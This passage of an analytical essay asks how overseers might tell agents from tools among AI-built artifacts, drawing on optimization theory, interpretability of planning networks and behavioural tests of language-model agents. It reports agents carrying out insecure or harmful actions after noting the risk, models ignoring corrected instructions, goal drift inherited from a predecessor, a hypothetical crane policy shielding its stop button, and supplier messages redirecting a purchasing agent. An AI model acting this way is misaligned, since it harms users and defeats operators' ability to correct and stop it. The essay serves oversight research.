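Alex Flint's definition of an optimizing system is based on recovery rather than improbability. In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Krakovna and Kumar (2021) describe such a system as one that tends to reach one of a few target states from any starting point in a much larger set, called the "basin of attraction", even if something disturbs it along the way. A ball in a valley qualifies, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes and does so again if someone pushes it. A satellite doesn't, because a push puts it into a different orbit and it has no tendency to return.

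Some ordinary software qualifies too. A program can find the square root of 2 by starting with a guess *x* and repeatedly replacing it with the average of *x* and 2/*x*. If it starts at 1, its next guesses are 1.5, 1.417 and 1.414. If somebody changes the guess to 10 partway through, the program continues with 5.1, 2.75, 1.74, 1.44 and 1.41, and soon returns to the same answer. A program that looks up the root in a table has no guess to correct, so it fails the test even though its output is identical.

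Krakovna and Kumar make the idea precise in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that change by a fixed rule. A pattern is robust for a target within a set of contexts if it reaches the target in every one. A "block" of cells merely stays in place. An "eater" absorbs small incoming patterns and returns to its original shape. A larger set of contexts and a smaller target make a pattern look more like an optimizing system, although Krakovna and Kumar leave open how to measure either size.

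They also corrected an early mistake, which was to count the empty board as an optimizing system because small groups of cells added to it die out. Any finite pattern is equally robust to cells that die out far away from it, so by that standard every finite pattern would qualify. An overseer testing a program could make the same mistake by recording that it "recovers" from events that never affect it.

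Flint's definition applies to a whole system, including the thing that changes, and doesn't identify which part does the optimizing. A growing tree, for example, recovers from the loss of a branch, but no one part of it directs the growth of the rest. On the building site, the heater, the concrete, the thermometer and the thermostat rule together form an optimizing system. Removing the thermostat rule would end the recovery, but so would cutting the heater's power cable. An inheritance rule gives duties to a particular artifact, so applying one requires a reason to choose the thermostat rule over the cable.

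Retargetability, another of Flint's measures, offers a partial answer. A system is retargetable if a small change gives it a different target and leaves it just as able to recover. Changing two numbers in the thermostat rule makes the whole system settle at a higher temperature, whereas changes to the cable can only stop it. But moving the thermometer to a colder corner also raises the temperature of the concrete, so the test picks out the sensor as well.

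Retargetability has another drawback, which Krakovna and Kumar explain with a computer built out of Game of Life cells. The computer is easy to retarget because a new input gives it a new task, but any disturbance that alters the input also changes what it does. A corrigible artifact has to recover from accidents on the site while still accepting a new target from its operators.

### Bottle caps, livers and a Go master

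One way to find the responsible part is to remove it and see what gets worse. Under some definitions, a system is optimizing for a goal if the goal is better met than it would be if the system didn't exist or its parts were randomly rearranged. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, objected that a bottle cap meets this condition. Without the cap, the water would evaporate or spill, but the cap is just a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in.

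Filan conceded that the cap doesn't refute Yudkowsky's version, since "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description than one that gives the cap a goal. The other example, a human liver, is harder to dismiss. A person without a liver would die and earn nothing, so the liver greatly improves its owner's bank balance. It is also a complicated organ with no short mechanical description, yet it seems wrong to say that it is optimizing for money.

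The removal test fails even more broadly for artifacts. An AI system usually builds something because the outcome is better with it than without it, so every useful script, lock and spreadsheet would count as an optimizer.

The test can also miss real optimizers. Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a thought experiment about moral responsibility, in which a person freely decides to shoot someone, unaware that a brain implant would have forced the same act. In the new version, a fairly good Go player is thinking hard about how to win. The master Shin Jinseo stands behind the player and will take over if the player dies, vanishes or starts to play badly. Removing the player would improve the side's chances, so the definition implies that the player isn't optimizing to win.

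This situation is common in well-supervised workplaces. Suppose an expert operator stands by to take over whenever a crane policy fails. If the expert is better than the policy, removing the policy improves the work, so the policy no longer counts as an optimizer. Keeping an expert on standby is a sensible safety precaution, but it would exempt the policy from the inheritance rule.

A commenter on Filan's post replies that a player who only wanted the side to win should have let Shin play. The player might want to win personally, or might not know that Shin is there. Accounting for this ignorance means judging the player's choices by the player's own beliefs. The commenter accepts this but points out that someone must then extract those beliefs from the system, which is an unsolved problem for most artifacts.

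Another reply to the bottle cap example is that a real optimizer succeeds in many more circumstances. A superintelligent cap with manufacturing arms would keep the bottle closed even against people determined to open it, while anyone can twist off an ordinary cap. This reply also works for the Go player, who would still play well if Shin went home. But it requires a way to count circumstances. A concrete barrier keeps lorries out of a site in rain, frost and darkness, and never falls ill, so it can outperform a human guard in most conditions that actually occur. The guard does better only if unusual events, such as a driver with a forged pass, get enough weight, and choosing these weights is much like choosing a default distribution.

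### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) argues that the word "optimizer" covers two kinds of process. Selection tries out candidates and keeps the best. Simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm, constructs a possible solution, evaluates it and tries again, perhaps millions of times. A bad candidate does no harm, because only the final output matters. Control acts in the world and gets one attempt. A heat-seeking missile uses its sensors to decide how to steer, follows a single path, and cannot undo a wrong turn.

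The distinction explains why the solver's 100 bits are less controversial than a score for the crane. A selection process has an explicit set of candidates and objective, so an observer can compare its output with a random candidate. A controller takes only one path, so to score it the observer has to decide what else it could have done, what would have happened then, and often what it was trying to achieve.

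Demski finds no clean line between the two, and tests several:

- Selection might require perfect feedback on each candidate. But many search algorithms work with noisy estimates, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller.
- In selection, earlier choices might not affect how good later ones are. But a gambler choosing repeatedly among slot machines with fixed odds also meets this condition. This is still control, because every bad choice costs money.
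- Selection might be work whose intermediate results don't matter. Demski likes this proposal best, but evolution selects among organisms while it runs, and each of them has to survive in the meantime.

Many systems also combine the two. A chess program must play each real game well, which is control, but it chooses its moves by searching through positions that never reach the board, which is selection. Demski eventually suggests that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis that can both apply to the same object.

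The distinction between selection and control is therefore useful for examining a solver, though it defines an agent poorly. A route planner that compares routes on a map is selecting. If it tested each route by sending a real lorry and timing it, every trial would use fuel and block streets, and the same comparison would become a form of control. An overseer can often tell which is happening by checking what the program can affect before it returns its answer, without attributing any goals to it.

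But control alone doesn't imply much agency. Demski orders examples from bottle caps, which have no meaningful sensors or means of acting, to chess programs, with thermostats, plants and guided missiles in between. A definition that requires internal search excludes most of these examples, but Demski thinks something agent-like appears before search does. *Selection vs Control* suggests that a measure of "control power" might rate bottle caps very low and systems with complicated feedback high, but doesn't provide one.

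### The five artifacts

The scores below assume that all the listed outcomes are equally likely by default. The file size, site dimensions and number of suppliers are invented.

| Artifact | Outcome achieved | Score in bits | Recovers from disturbance | Selection or control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup script | Exact copy of a one-megabyte file | 8,000,000 | Yes, replaces a damaged copy the next night | Acts without sensing anything |
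| Thermostat rule | Right heater setting out of two | 1 | Yes | Control |
| Route planner | Shortest of 3.6 million orders | 21.8 | No, stops after answering | Selection |
| Crane policy | Load in the right 10 cm square on a site 50 m across | 17.9 | Yes, within the conditions it learned | Control |
| Language model with tools | Cheapest of 16 suppliers | 4 | Often | Control, possibly with selection inside |

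The backup script scores two million times as much as the language model because a megabyte file could have so many other contents. If the only outcomes counted are "copied" and "not copied", its score falls to 1 bit. Yudkowsky offers another way to discount the score. He observes that people judge all of a program's solutions together as no more impressive than the work of writing the program, so an overseer could credit the script's bits to its builder. But the same argument would credit the crane policy's bits to its training, which repeats the problem with the causal definition.

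The script also passes Flint's test, even though it ignores the world. If someone damages the second copy of the site plans, the next run restores it. The script and the two servers therefore form an optimizing system whose target is a matching pair of files. The system can recover from damage to the copy but not to the original.

A low score and a positive result on Flint's test are both reasonable for the thermostat rule, which recovers from an open window but not from a broken heater and has only one way to act. An overseer who wanted to exempt it would have to require recovery from a wider range of disturbances, and the size of that range would in effect be the threshold.

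The route planner looks most like a tool under Flint's and Demski's approaches, because the finished program does nothing to replace a printed route that a driver loses. This classification differs from that of the agents-and-devices test and seems closer to what an inheritance rule needs. It holds only while a person decides whether to use the route. A program that sends each new route straight to the lorries, and requests another route whenever a lorry gets stuck, is a controller that contains a planner.

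The crane policy's score of 17.9 bits depends heavily on the default. The calculation works if the default is a crane that drops loads at random, but an idle crane has zero probability of putting the load in its place, which makes the score infinite. Neither score shows why the policy succeeds. In *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive*, Douglas (2026) warns against confusing behaviour guided by predictions with behaviour that some process selected because it worked. Training selected the crane policy's behaviour, whether or not the policy also makes predictions. Flint's test is more useful here because it counts the frozen policy as part of an optimizing system if the policy steadies a load after a gust of wind. An overseer could add pressing the stop button to the list of disturbances and check that the crane does not recover from it.

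The language model's 4 bits greatly understate what it can do, since choosing a supplier is only one step in its work. It can order elsewhere if the supplier cancels, and it can complain and reorder if a delivery goes missing, which are good reasons to treat it as part of an optimizing system. But it is also easy to retarget, because both its instructions and the suppliers' messages arrive as text. A message that gets it to buy something else could look like a failure to recover, so a test that required robustness to every message might wrongly exempt it. The overseer would have to check whether the model then pursues the new order as persistently as the old one.

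## Whether an agent must search internally for good actions

MEG and optimization power depend only on a system's moves and their outcomes. Another view is that agency depends on how a system works inside, so a two-line rule and a planner could differ in agency even if they always make the same moves.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known definition of this kind. A system is an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A bottle cap isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search.

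### Agency as a mechanical fact

Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with trained networks. Training searches through possible settings of a network's parameters, and it may find a network that also runs a search. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one used in training. They warn that safety properties of the training process may not transfer to the mesa-optimizer, which is close to the worry behind the inheritance rule. However, the builder they usually have in mind is a simple training algorithm, not an AI system that chooses to make an agent.

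In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Hubinger explained why he and his coauthors didn't define optimizers by behaviour. Suppose training rewards a network for reaching the end of small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the end. The network then faces larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. A network that learned to seek the arrow and one that learned to seek the end behave identically in training. A third network that has only heuristics and no objective might also behave the same way. These networks can behave very differently in the larger mazes, and Hubinger argued that predicting their behaviour there requires looking at their internals.

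Filan, who published the bottle cap objection, later wrote that it expressed a view that shapes Filan's own research, that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works. Filan had hoped for a definition that someone could check against source code without running it. Such a definition would suit an overseer who needs a verdict before release, but as far as Filan knew, nobody had developed one.

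### Applying the definition

The route planner clearly qualifies as an optimizer because it generates routes, adds up the length of each and keeps the shortest. The backup script and the thermostat rule don't qualify, because neither compares options.

Whether the crane policy is an optimizer depends on what training produced. It is one if it simulates several paths for the load and picks the one that ends closest to the target, but not if it has only learned which movement suits each camera image, however capable it is. For the same reason, it is uncertain whether the language model with tools is an optimizer. The model might also compare suppliers in written notes, and the overseer could then read part of the search directly.

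Some of these classifications are awkward for an inheritance rule. The planner would be subject to the same requirements as an agent, even though it stops after answering. So would a ten-line script that fits a straight line to temperature readings by repeated small adjustments, since Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers. But a builder could run the planner on every expected map, save the answers in a table and hand over only the table, which would be exempt even though it returns the same routes.

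Hubinger and colleagues are fundamentally worried about systems that optimize for a coherent but unsafe objective. They acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such optimization.

### Whether to exempt a capable policy that doesn't search

The main argument for an exemption is that a policy without search can handle only what its training prepared it for. Hubinger and colleagues support this with a simple model. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend, and the environment has N situations that each need a different policy. Giving the network the ability to apply *x* bits of search to any situation costs f(*x*) bits. The remaining bits go into tuning its responses, divided among the N situations. The total optimization in each situation is therefore

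(P − f(*x*)) / N + *x*.

Suppose each bit of search replaces 50 bits of tuning, spread evenly across the situations in training. With 10 situations, an extra bit of search means 5 fewer bits of tuning for each, so it isn't worthwhile. With 1,000 situations, each loses only 0.05 bits, so training should favour search. By this reasoning, a crane policy that works well on thousands of different sites probably searches, and one that doesn't search is probably competent only in familiar conditions.

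Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The blog post *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* objects that search also uses computation and memory, which a network with fixed amounts of both could use for a better policy. The post leaves open whether training selects for other goal-directed behaviour, such as control. If this objection is right, very capable policies without search could be common, and exempting them would leave a large gap in the rule.

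A policy without search can also pursue the wrong thing competently. The blog post *malign generalization without internal search* describes a hypothetical lunar lander trained in a simulator where the landing pad is always red, although pads are actually marked by a pair of flags. The lander learns three rules: adjust the thrusters one way if red ground is to the left, the other way if it is to the right, and descend if it is directly below. On a site with a blue pad and a red crater, it would steer skilfully into the crater. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines this kind of failure without Hubinger and colleagues' assumptions about internal structure.

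One commenter on the lunar lander post argues that such simple policies aren't capable enough to pose a serious risk, and that robust capabilities probably require optimization. The post answers that simple rules could call powerful subroutines, such as one that computes the fastest route to Paris. The commenter considers this optimization too, with the rules choosing the objective. An overseer could accept either description, since a test for search should find the subroutine regardless. The original lander is a harder case for the exemption because it has no such subroutine.

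The definition might also exclude humans. The blog post *is the term mesa optimizer too narrow* argues that people usually consider only a few alternatives and that the brain probably has no explicit objective function. One reply compares three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape, Carol would leave only if she found an open door, and Bob lives like Carol but spends an hour a day planning to escape. If the prison has five independent layers of security that each work 90% of the time, Carol has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding them all open. Bob, like Alice, can arrange for all five to fail at once. An overseer should therefore ask whether any part of an artifact's behaviour comes from search, even if most of it doesn't.

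The crane policy learned to keep its arm in front of the stop button. If it learned this as a fixed response, moving the button solves the problem, but if it searches for actions, it might find a new way to block the button. That is a good reason to demand stronger safeguards for policies that search, but both kinds need a stop function because the operators need to be able to stop the crane.

### Training a classifier to recognise goals

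An overseer can search ordinary source code for a loop that generates options and a function that scores them. In a trained network, the overseer has only the weights and the activations, the numbers the network computes while running. A classifier like that of Xu and Rivera would let the overseer inspect these with little effort, because nobody would have to work out how each network functions.

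Their method relies on the difference between sparse and dense rewards. A sparse reward function gives rewards in only a few states, so doing well on it should require considering consequences many steps ahead. The score is again a ratio, the probability of getting a policy by optimising a random sparse reward function divided by the probability of getting it by optimising a random dense one. If a classifier trained on equal numbers of policies from each kind of reward function gives a policy a probability *c* of coming from the sparse kind, the ratio is *c*/(1 − *c*), so *c* = 0.8 gives a score of 4.

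In the language-model experiment, the sparse version got feedback on one random word fragment per text and the dense version on all of them. The classifier also correctly rated a model trained on ten fragments per text between the two.

This is weak evidence about goals. The loss on a randomly chosen fragment is, on average, about the same as the loss on the whole text, so both versions learn towards the same target and the sparse one gets less feedback. The classifier might be detecting the effects of noisier training rather than a difference in whether the models pursue goals.

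Xu and Rivera's tests in simpler environments add to this doubt:

- In random environments with ten states, where their definition applies most directly, their classifiers were not good enough to separate policies for sparse and dense rewards.
- In a simulated taxi game, classifiers did separate the two kinds. But when Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in other policies so that they got stuck in loops, the ratings stayed about the same.
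- Taxi policies computed with 1,000 rounds of tree search, a standard planning method, got roughly the same rating as the policies they started from.

Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they have no ground truth for goal-directedness to check the classifiers against. An overseer could use such a classifier to learn something about how a model was trained, but not to decide whether the model searches internally for good actions.

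### Finding plans inside game-playing networks

A more direct check is to look for plans inside the agent. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* for a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error, without being given an explicit model of the game. Bush and colleagues count a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

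They first trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted which side the player would next enter it from, if at all. Another predicted which way the player would next push a box off it. These probes did much better than ones that saw only the board, which suggests that the network had already worked out much of its future path.

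Together, the predictions formed routes from the boxes to the targets. The routes grew from both ends, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. The decoded plans became more accurate when the researchers made the player wait five steps before moving.

The network might still have represented these routes without using them, so Bush and colleagues tried to change its plans. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the network normally takes the short one. They then altered its activations to mark the short route as unused and to point towards the long one. The intervention succeeded if the player solved the level by the long route. The results for the network's last layer were:

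| Route that the researchers changed | Success using trained probes | Success using random probes |
|---|---|---|
| The player's | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the first layer, changing a box's route worked only 56.2% of the time, compared with 31.5% for random probes. Even so, the overall pattern is strong evidence that the plans influence behaviour.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had already found that a similar network contained plans, which predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. That network sometimes moved in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute.

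Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then traced part of the planning algorithm in the weights. The network has 96 internal channels, each a grid matching the board, and 59 of them store the plan. A high value on a square means that the plan moves a box or the player from there in the channel's direction. Some weights extend each route square by square. An obstacle produces negative values, which spread back along the route and erase it. If two routes for a box compete, the one with higher values suppresses the other.

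Deleting the stored information in the 59 plan channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Taufeeque and colleagues could also redirect the player more reliably by changing the channels than by using probes. Changing the channels for the player's own movement worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for probes. They explain that the probes also picked up channels that only correlate with the plan. An overseer who stops after finding a successful probe could therefore misidentify what drives the artifact.

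Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers exist. The evidence that the network searches internally is strong, but its objective is less clear. The researchers interpret the values in the plan channels as a learned estimate of how good each move is. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, yet these values don't record the length of a route. The network tends to choose short routes only because they usually connect a box to a target first. Whether this amounts to an explicitly represented objective depends on how strictly one reads the definition. The researchers also could not interpret 21 of the channels.

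These networks closely resemble the crane policy. Their parameters are fixed after training, so the causal definition would exempt them, but a test for internal search would not.

Chess networks provide similar evidence. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examined Leela Chess Zero's policy network without the program's external search and found that it considers future moves in some positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, though this varies greatly with the position. AlphaGo's policy network, which seemed purely reactive in the discussion of the intentional stance, might therefore look ahead too. But according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), learned priors can override look-ahead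 in a chess network, so even a network that searches may not act on the result.

### What it would take to check every artifact

Bush and colleagues had the network's weights, a simulator, thousands of recorded games and a good guess about what a plan would look like. The network's internal grids also helped, because they match the board square by square. An overseer with the same access to the crane policy could start by looking for future positions of the load. The overseer would find it much harder to guess how the materials-ordering model would represent a plan to favour one supplier.

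*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) points out that most successful explanations of networks concern narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and that agents add further challenges. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, most methods for tracing a computation account for one word fragment at a time, while a single order for timber could involve thousands of fragments. The review describes such limits as open challenges, not fundamental barriers, but reports a clear gap between explaining a mechanism and guaranteeing safety.

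A partial explanation is much more useful for showing that the rule applies to an artifact than for justifying an exemption, because an exemption requires showing that there is no search. If changing a decoded plan changes the behaviour in the predicted way, the overseer has good evidence of planning. But finding no plan may mean only that the probes looked for the wrong thing.

The work involved is another obstacle, although AI systems could do some of it. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and the question that Bush and colleagues had studied, but not their findings. On average, the team rediscovered 75.8% of the findings, compared with at most 19.2% for other automated research systems. The team was good at finding suitable probes but struggled with interventions, and it missed that the network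 plans from both ends. An overseer could probably automate the search for plans sooner than the more convincing test of changing them. Because this network does plan, the experiment doesn't show how often such a team would report a plan in a network that has none.

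## Tests of goal-directedness on language-model agents

A behavioural test requires only running the system, unlike a search for plans inside a network. Researchers have run several behavioural tests on language-model agents like the one that orders building materials.

### Separating effort from ability

A language model that fails at a task may be unable to do it, or may not be using the abilities it has. Everitt and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, count only the second as a lack of goal-directedness. Their score is

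GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀).

R is the system's average performance, R₀ is the average performance of random choices, and R* is what the system would achieve if it fully used its relevant abilities. A score of 1 means the system does as well as it can, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated its abilities.

The hard part is estimating R*. In one task, a model is given three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error of about 10%, so a careful model averages several readings of each block. In a separate test, the researchers ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and they record its errors. A simulation then adds these errors to the true heights and picks the two blocks that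 seem tallest. The average height of the simulated towers is the estimate of R*.

With four blocks, two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. If a model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm but averages only 16.2 cm, it achieves 1.2 cm of a possible 1.8 cm gain over random choice, so it scores 0.67. A second model that measures poorly and could average only 16.0 cm scores 1 if it reaches that average, although its towers are shorter. These performance figures are invented to illustrate how the score separates lack of ability from lack of effort.

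Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and started building without doing so. Most models scored below 1, where 1 means full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models ranked in roughly the same order on tasks that involved dividing blocks into two equal towers or building towers despite random disturbances, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait.

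A decline in performance as conversations get longer doesn't fully explain the results. When the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they tackled the whole task on their own. The models also nearly always understood how the steps fitted together, although some tasks needed a hint that the first arrangement might not be the best.

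A competing goal is harder to rule out. If training rewarded a model for short answers, the model might stop measuring early to keep its answer short. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, so a low score doesn't show that the model lacks goals.

The measure would also do poorly at separating agents from tools. The thermostat rule can read a temperature and switch a heater, and it always uses both abilities fully, so it would score 1, above most of the language models. Everitt and colleagues designed the measure to compare language models. It has a narrower use in an inheritance rule, where it can stop an overseer from exempting a model just because the model is weak.

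### A language model in a grid

Arghal and colleagues address the same problem by comparing a model's moves with what it appears to represent internally. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model with downloadable weights, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. The grids were 7 to 15 squares on a side and ranged from open floors to mazes. The model saw the whole map and chose one move at a time. It attempted each of 300 grids ten times, and the researchers counted how many of its moves lay on a shortest route.

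On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the agent's moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on the largest. Walls had a larger effect, with accuracy falling from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in full mazes. This pattern fits a system that is trying to reach the goal but sometimes miscalculates.

The researchers then reflected or rotated each grid, swapped its rows and columns, or exchanged the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected any of their measures. This is only limited evidence against a fixed habit, such as moving right. If that habit helps in random grids as often as it hurts, reflecting them all leaves the average unchanged. The high accuracy is better evidence, because no fixed direction would lead to the goal in so many different grids.

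Three further tests added a key to the grid. In the first, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. In the second, there was no door, but the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In the third, two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up that key 67.3% of the time.

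Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from its training texts that keys mean progress in games. The prompt is another possible cause, since the instructions for all three tests stated that the agent must pick up a key before opening a door. Either way, the last test shows how a measure can fail to detect a preference. Both routes are optimal, so a score that counts only optimal moves gives them the same result. Similarly, a score based on cost would not detect a purchasing program's preference for one of two equally cheap suppliers.

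### What the probes add

The model may make a wrong move because it is mistaken about where things are. To test for this, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations before it started to reason. A small neural network identified about 70% of squares correctly. A linear probe identified only 39.1% on grids where the network reached 75.7%, so the information doesn't seem to be stored in a simple form. The reconstructed maps placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but many walls were missing or in the wrong place.

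The researchers then checked whether each move would have been optimal on the reconstructed map.

| Side of grid | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the reconstructed map | Wrong moves that were optimal on the reconstructed map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

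On average, 57.9% of the wrong moves made sense on the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the failures comes from inaccurate representations rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but the table shows that the moves fit the real grid at least as well as the reconstructed one at every grid size. When a move was wrong on the reconstructed map, it was usually right on the real grid, 61% of the time on the largest grids and 87% on the smallest. Many errors in the maps must therefore come from the probe, and some of the model's wrong moves would match a faulty map by chance.

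The probes also recovered part of the model's plan. A decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time from activations recorded after reasoning, compared with 41.5% from those recorded before it. The earlier activations worked better for sequences of five or more moves, so reasoning may shift the model's activations from the overall route towards the next step. From the earlier activations, the decoder got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time, although a decoder could beat that by learning that routes often continue in a straight line.

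This is weaker evidence of planning than there is for the Sokoban networks, whose behaviour changed when researchers altered their plans. Arghal and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS-20B's activations with ones from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else. This changed none of 456 moves when done one layer at a time. Replacing the activations in all layers at once always changed the move, but replacing so much doesn't show which part represents the goal. The probes therefore suggest a possible explanation for the model's mistakes but don't establish that the decoded map or plan causes its moves.

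### Blind goal-directedness

A high rate of "goal-directedness" in another well-known test is not good news. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, studied agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They define blind goal-directedness as a tendency to pursue the user's goal regardless of feasibility, safety, reliability or context. Their 90 tasks fall into three equal groups:

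- The context makes an innocent request harmful. For example, the user asks the agent to post the contents of a file, which turns out to hold a threat.
- The request is ambiguous. The user asks for a script that tidies a folder, and the agent runs one of two scripts without reading it and deletes all the files.
- The request is contradictory or impossible, such as protecting confidential files by giving everyone full access to them.

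Another language model, o4-mini, judged the runs. It received the instruction, a note on what to look for in that task, the agent's reasoning and actions, and a text description of the screen at each step. It recorded whether the agent intended to take the undesired action and whether the agent completed it. On 48 runs that three of the researchers had labelled by hand, the judge agreed with the majority label 93.75% of the time. All 48 runs came from one agent, GPT-4.1, so this result is weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy on the other eight agents.

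| Agent | Showed the undesired intention | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 21.1% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 17.7% |
| Average of all nine agents | 80.8% | 41.3% |

The researchers refined the tasks until they reliably produced the behaviour, so these rates don't apply to ordinary computer work. The rates do show that the agents often fail to stop when they should. In one run, o4-mini wrote that the requested file permissions were insecure, recommended safer ones, and then set the insecure ones.

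Blind goal-directedness differs from the property that Everitt and colleagues measure, and an agent can show the first while scoring badly on the second. For example, a user wants to protect confidential files but suggests giving everyone full access to them. An agent that follows the suggestion counts as blindly goal-directed. But if R were the security of the files, the same agent would score badly on Everitt and colleagues' measure, because it knew a safer setting and didn't use it.

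A tool can also be blind in this sense. The backup script copies corrupted plans over the last good version without checking them, and nobody would call it more of an agent for that. A high rate of blind goal-directedness is a reason to supervise an artifact, but it does not show whether the artifact is an agent.

### Stronger models and changed instructions

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models keep to a goal over time. Each model managed a simulated portfolio with instructions to maximise profit, while messages and news urged it to cut emissions instead. No investment served both aims. The drift score is the share of the budget in investments that serve the wrong aim. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, drifted. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the others showed practically no drift over 30 steps.

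The result changed when the newer models took over a portfolio after GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 steps. Their instructions were still to maximise profit, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B generally continued the drift. Other models seemed to recognise the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. This matters for chains of AI-built agents, where one agent often continues another's work. A model could get a perfect score for persistence on a test that starts from an empty history, yet might still adopt whatever its predecessor was doing.

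In another experiment, Menon and colleagues changed the instructions from profit to emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually changed course. The researchers could not tell whether the models that kept maximising profit had missed the change or ignored it. Either way, an overseer who rewarded persistence would give a good score to a system that had failed to accept a correction. The researchers warn that agents that strongly resist drift may lack corrigibility.

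Some proposed scales of agency reward persistence. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, suggest scoring systems from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence, and averaging the five scores. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for agents, a system scores only 1 for purpose if it can restate its goals but is unstable or easy to redirect. The test concerns resistance to adversarial redirection, so its users would have to treat a supplier's attempt to change the goal differently from an operator's. Otherwise a corrigible agent could score lower than one that ignores its operators. Chiappetta and Mahari have proposed the test but not yet run it.

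### Weights, prompt or whole loop

Part of the score seems to come from the weights. In the block tasks, models kept roughly the same ranking, and a prompt telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" didn't bring it close to full use of its abilities. But with the same weights, it performed worse when a prompt said that its answer didn't matter.

Prompts had a much larger effect on blind goal-directedness. When Shayegani and colleagues asked agents to pause and reflect before each step, the rate of undesired intentions fell from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1. An overseer who tested the materials-ordering model with a careful prompt would learn little about how it behaves after someone shortens the prompt to save money.

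The software around a model also affects its behavior. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave computer-use agents 300 tasks with harmless instructions in which harm arose along the way. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 73.0% of tasks when it worked alone and in 92.7% when GPT-5 divided the work and Claude carried out the pieces. The rates were also higher when Claude played both roles, so the extra model isn't the whole explanation. Ding and colleagues found that dividing a task hides its harmful purpose from the model doing each part. Tests of each model alone would therefore underestimate the danger of the combination.

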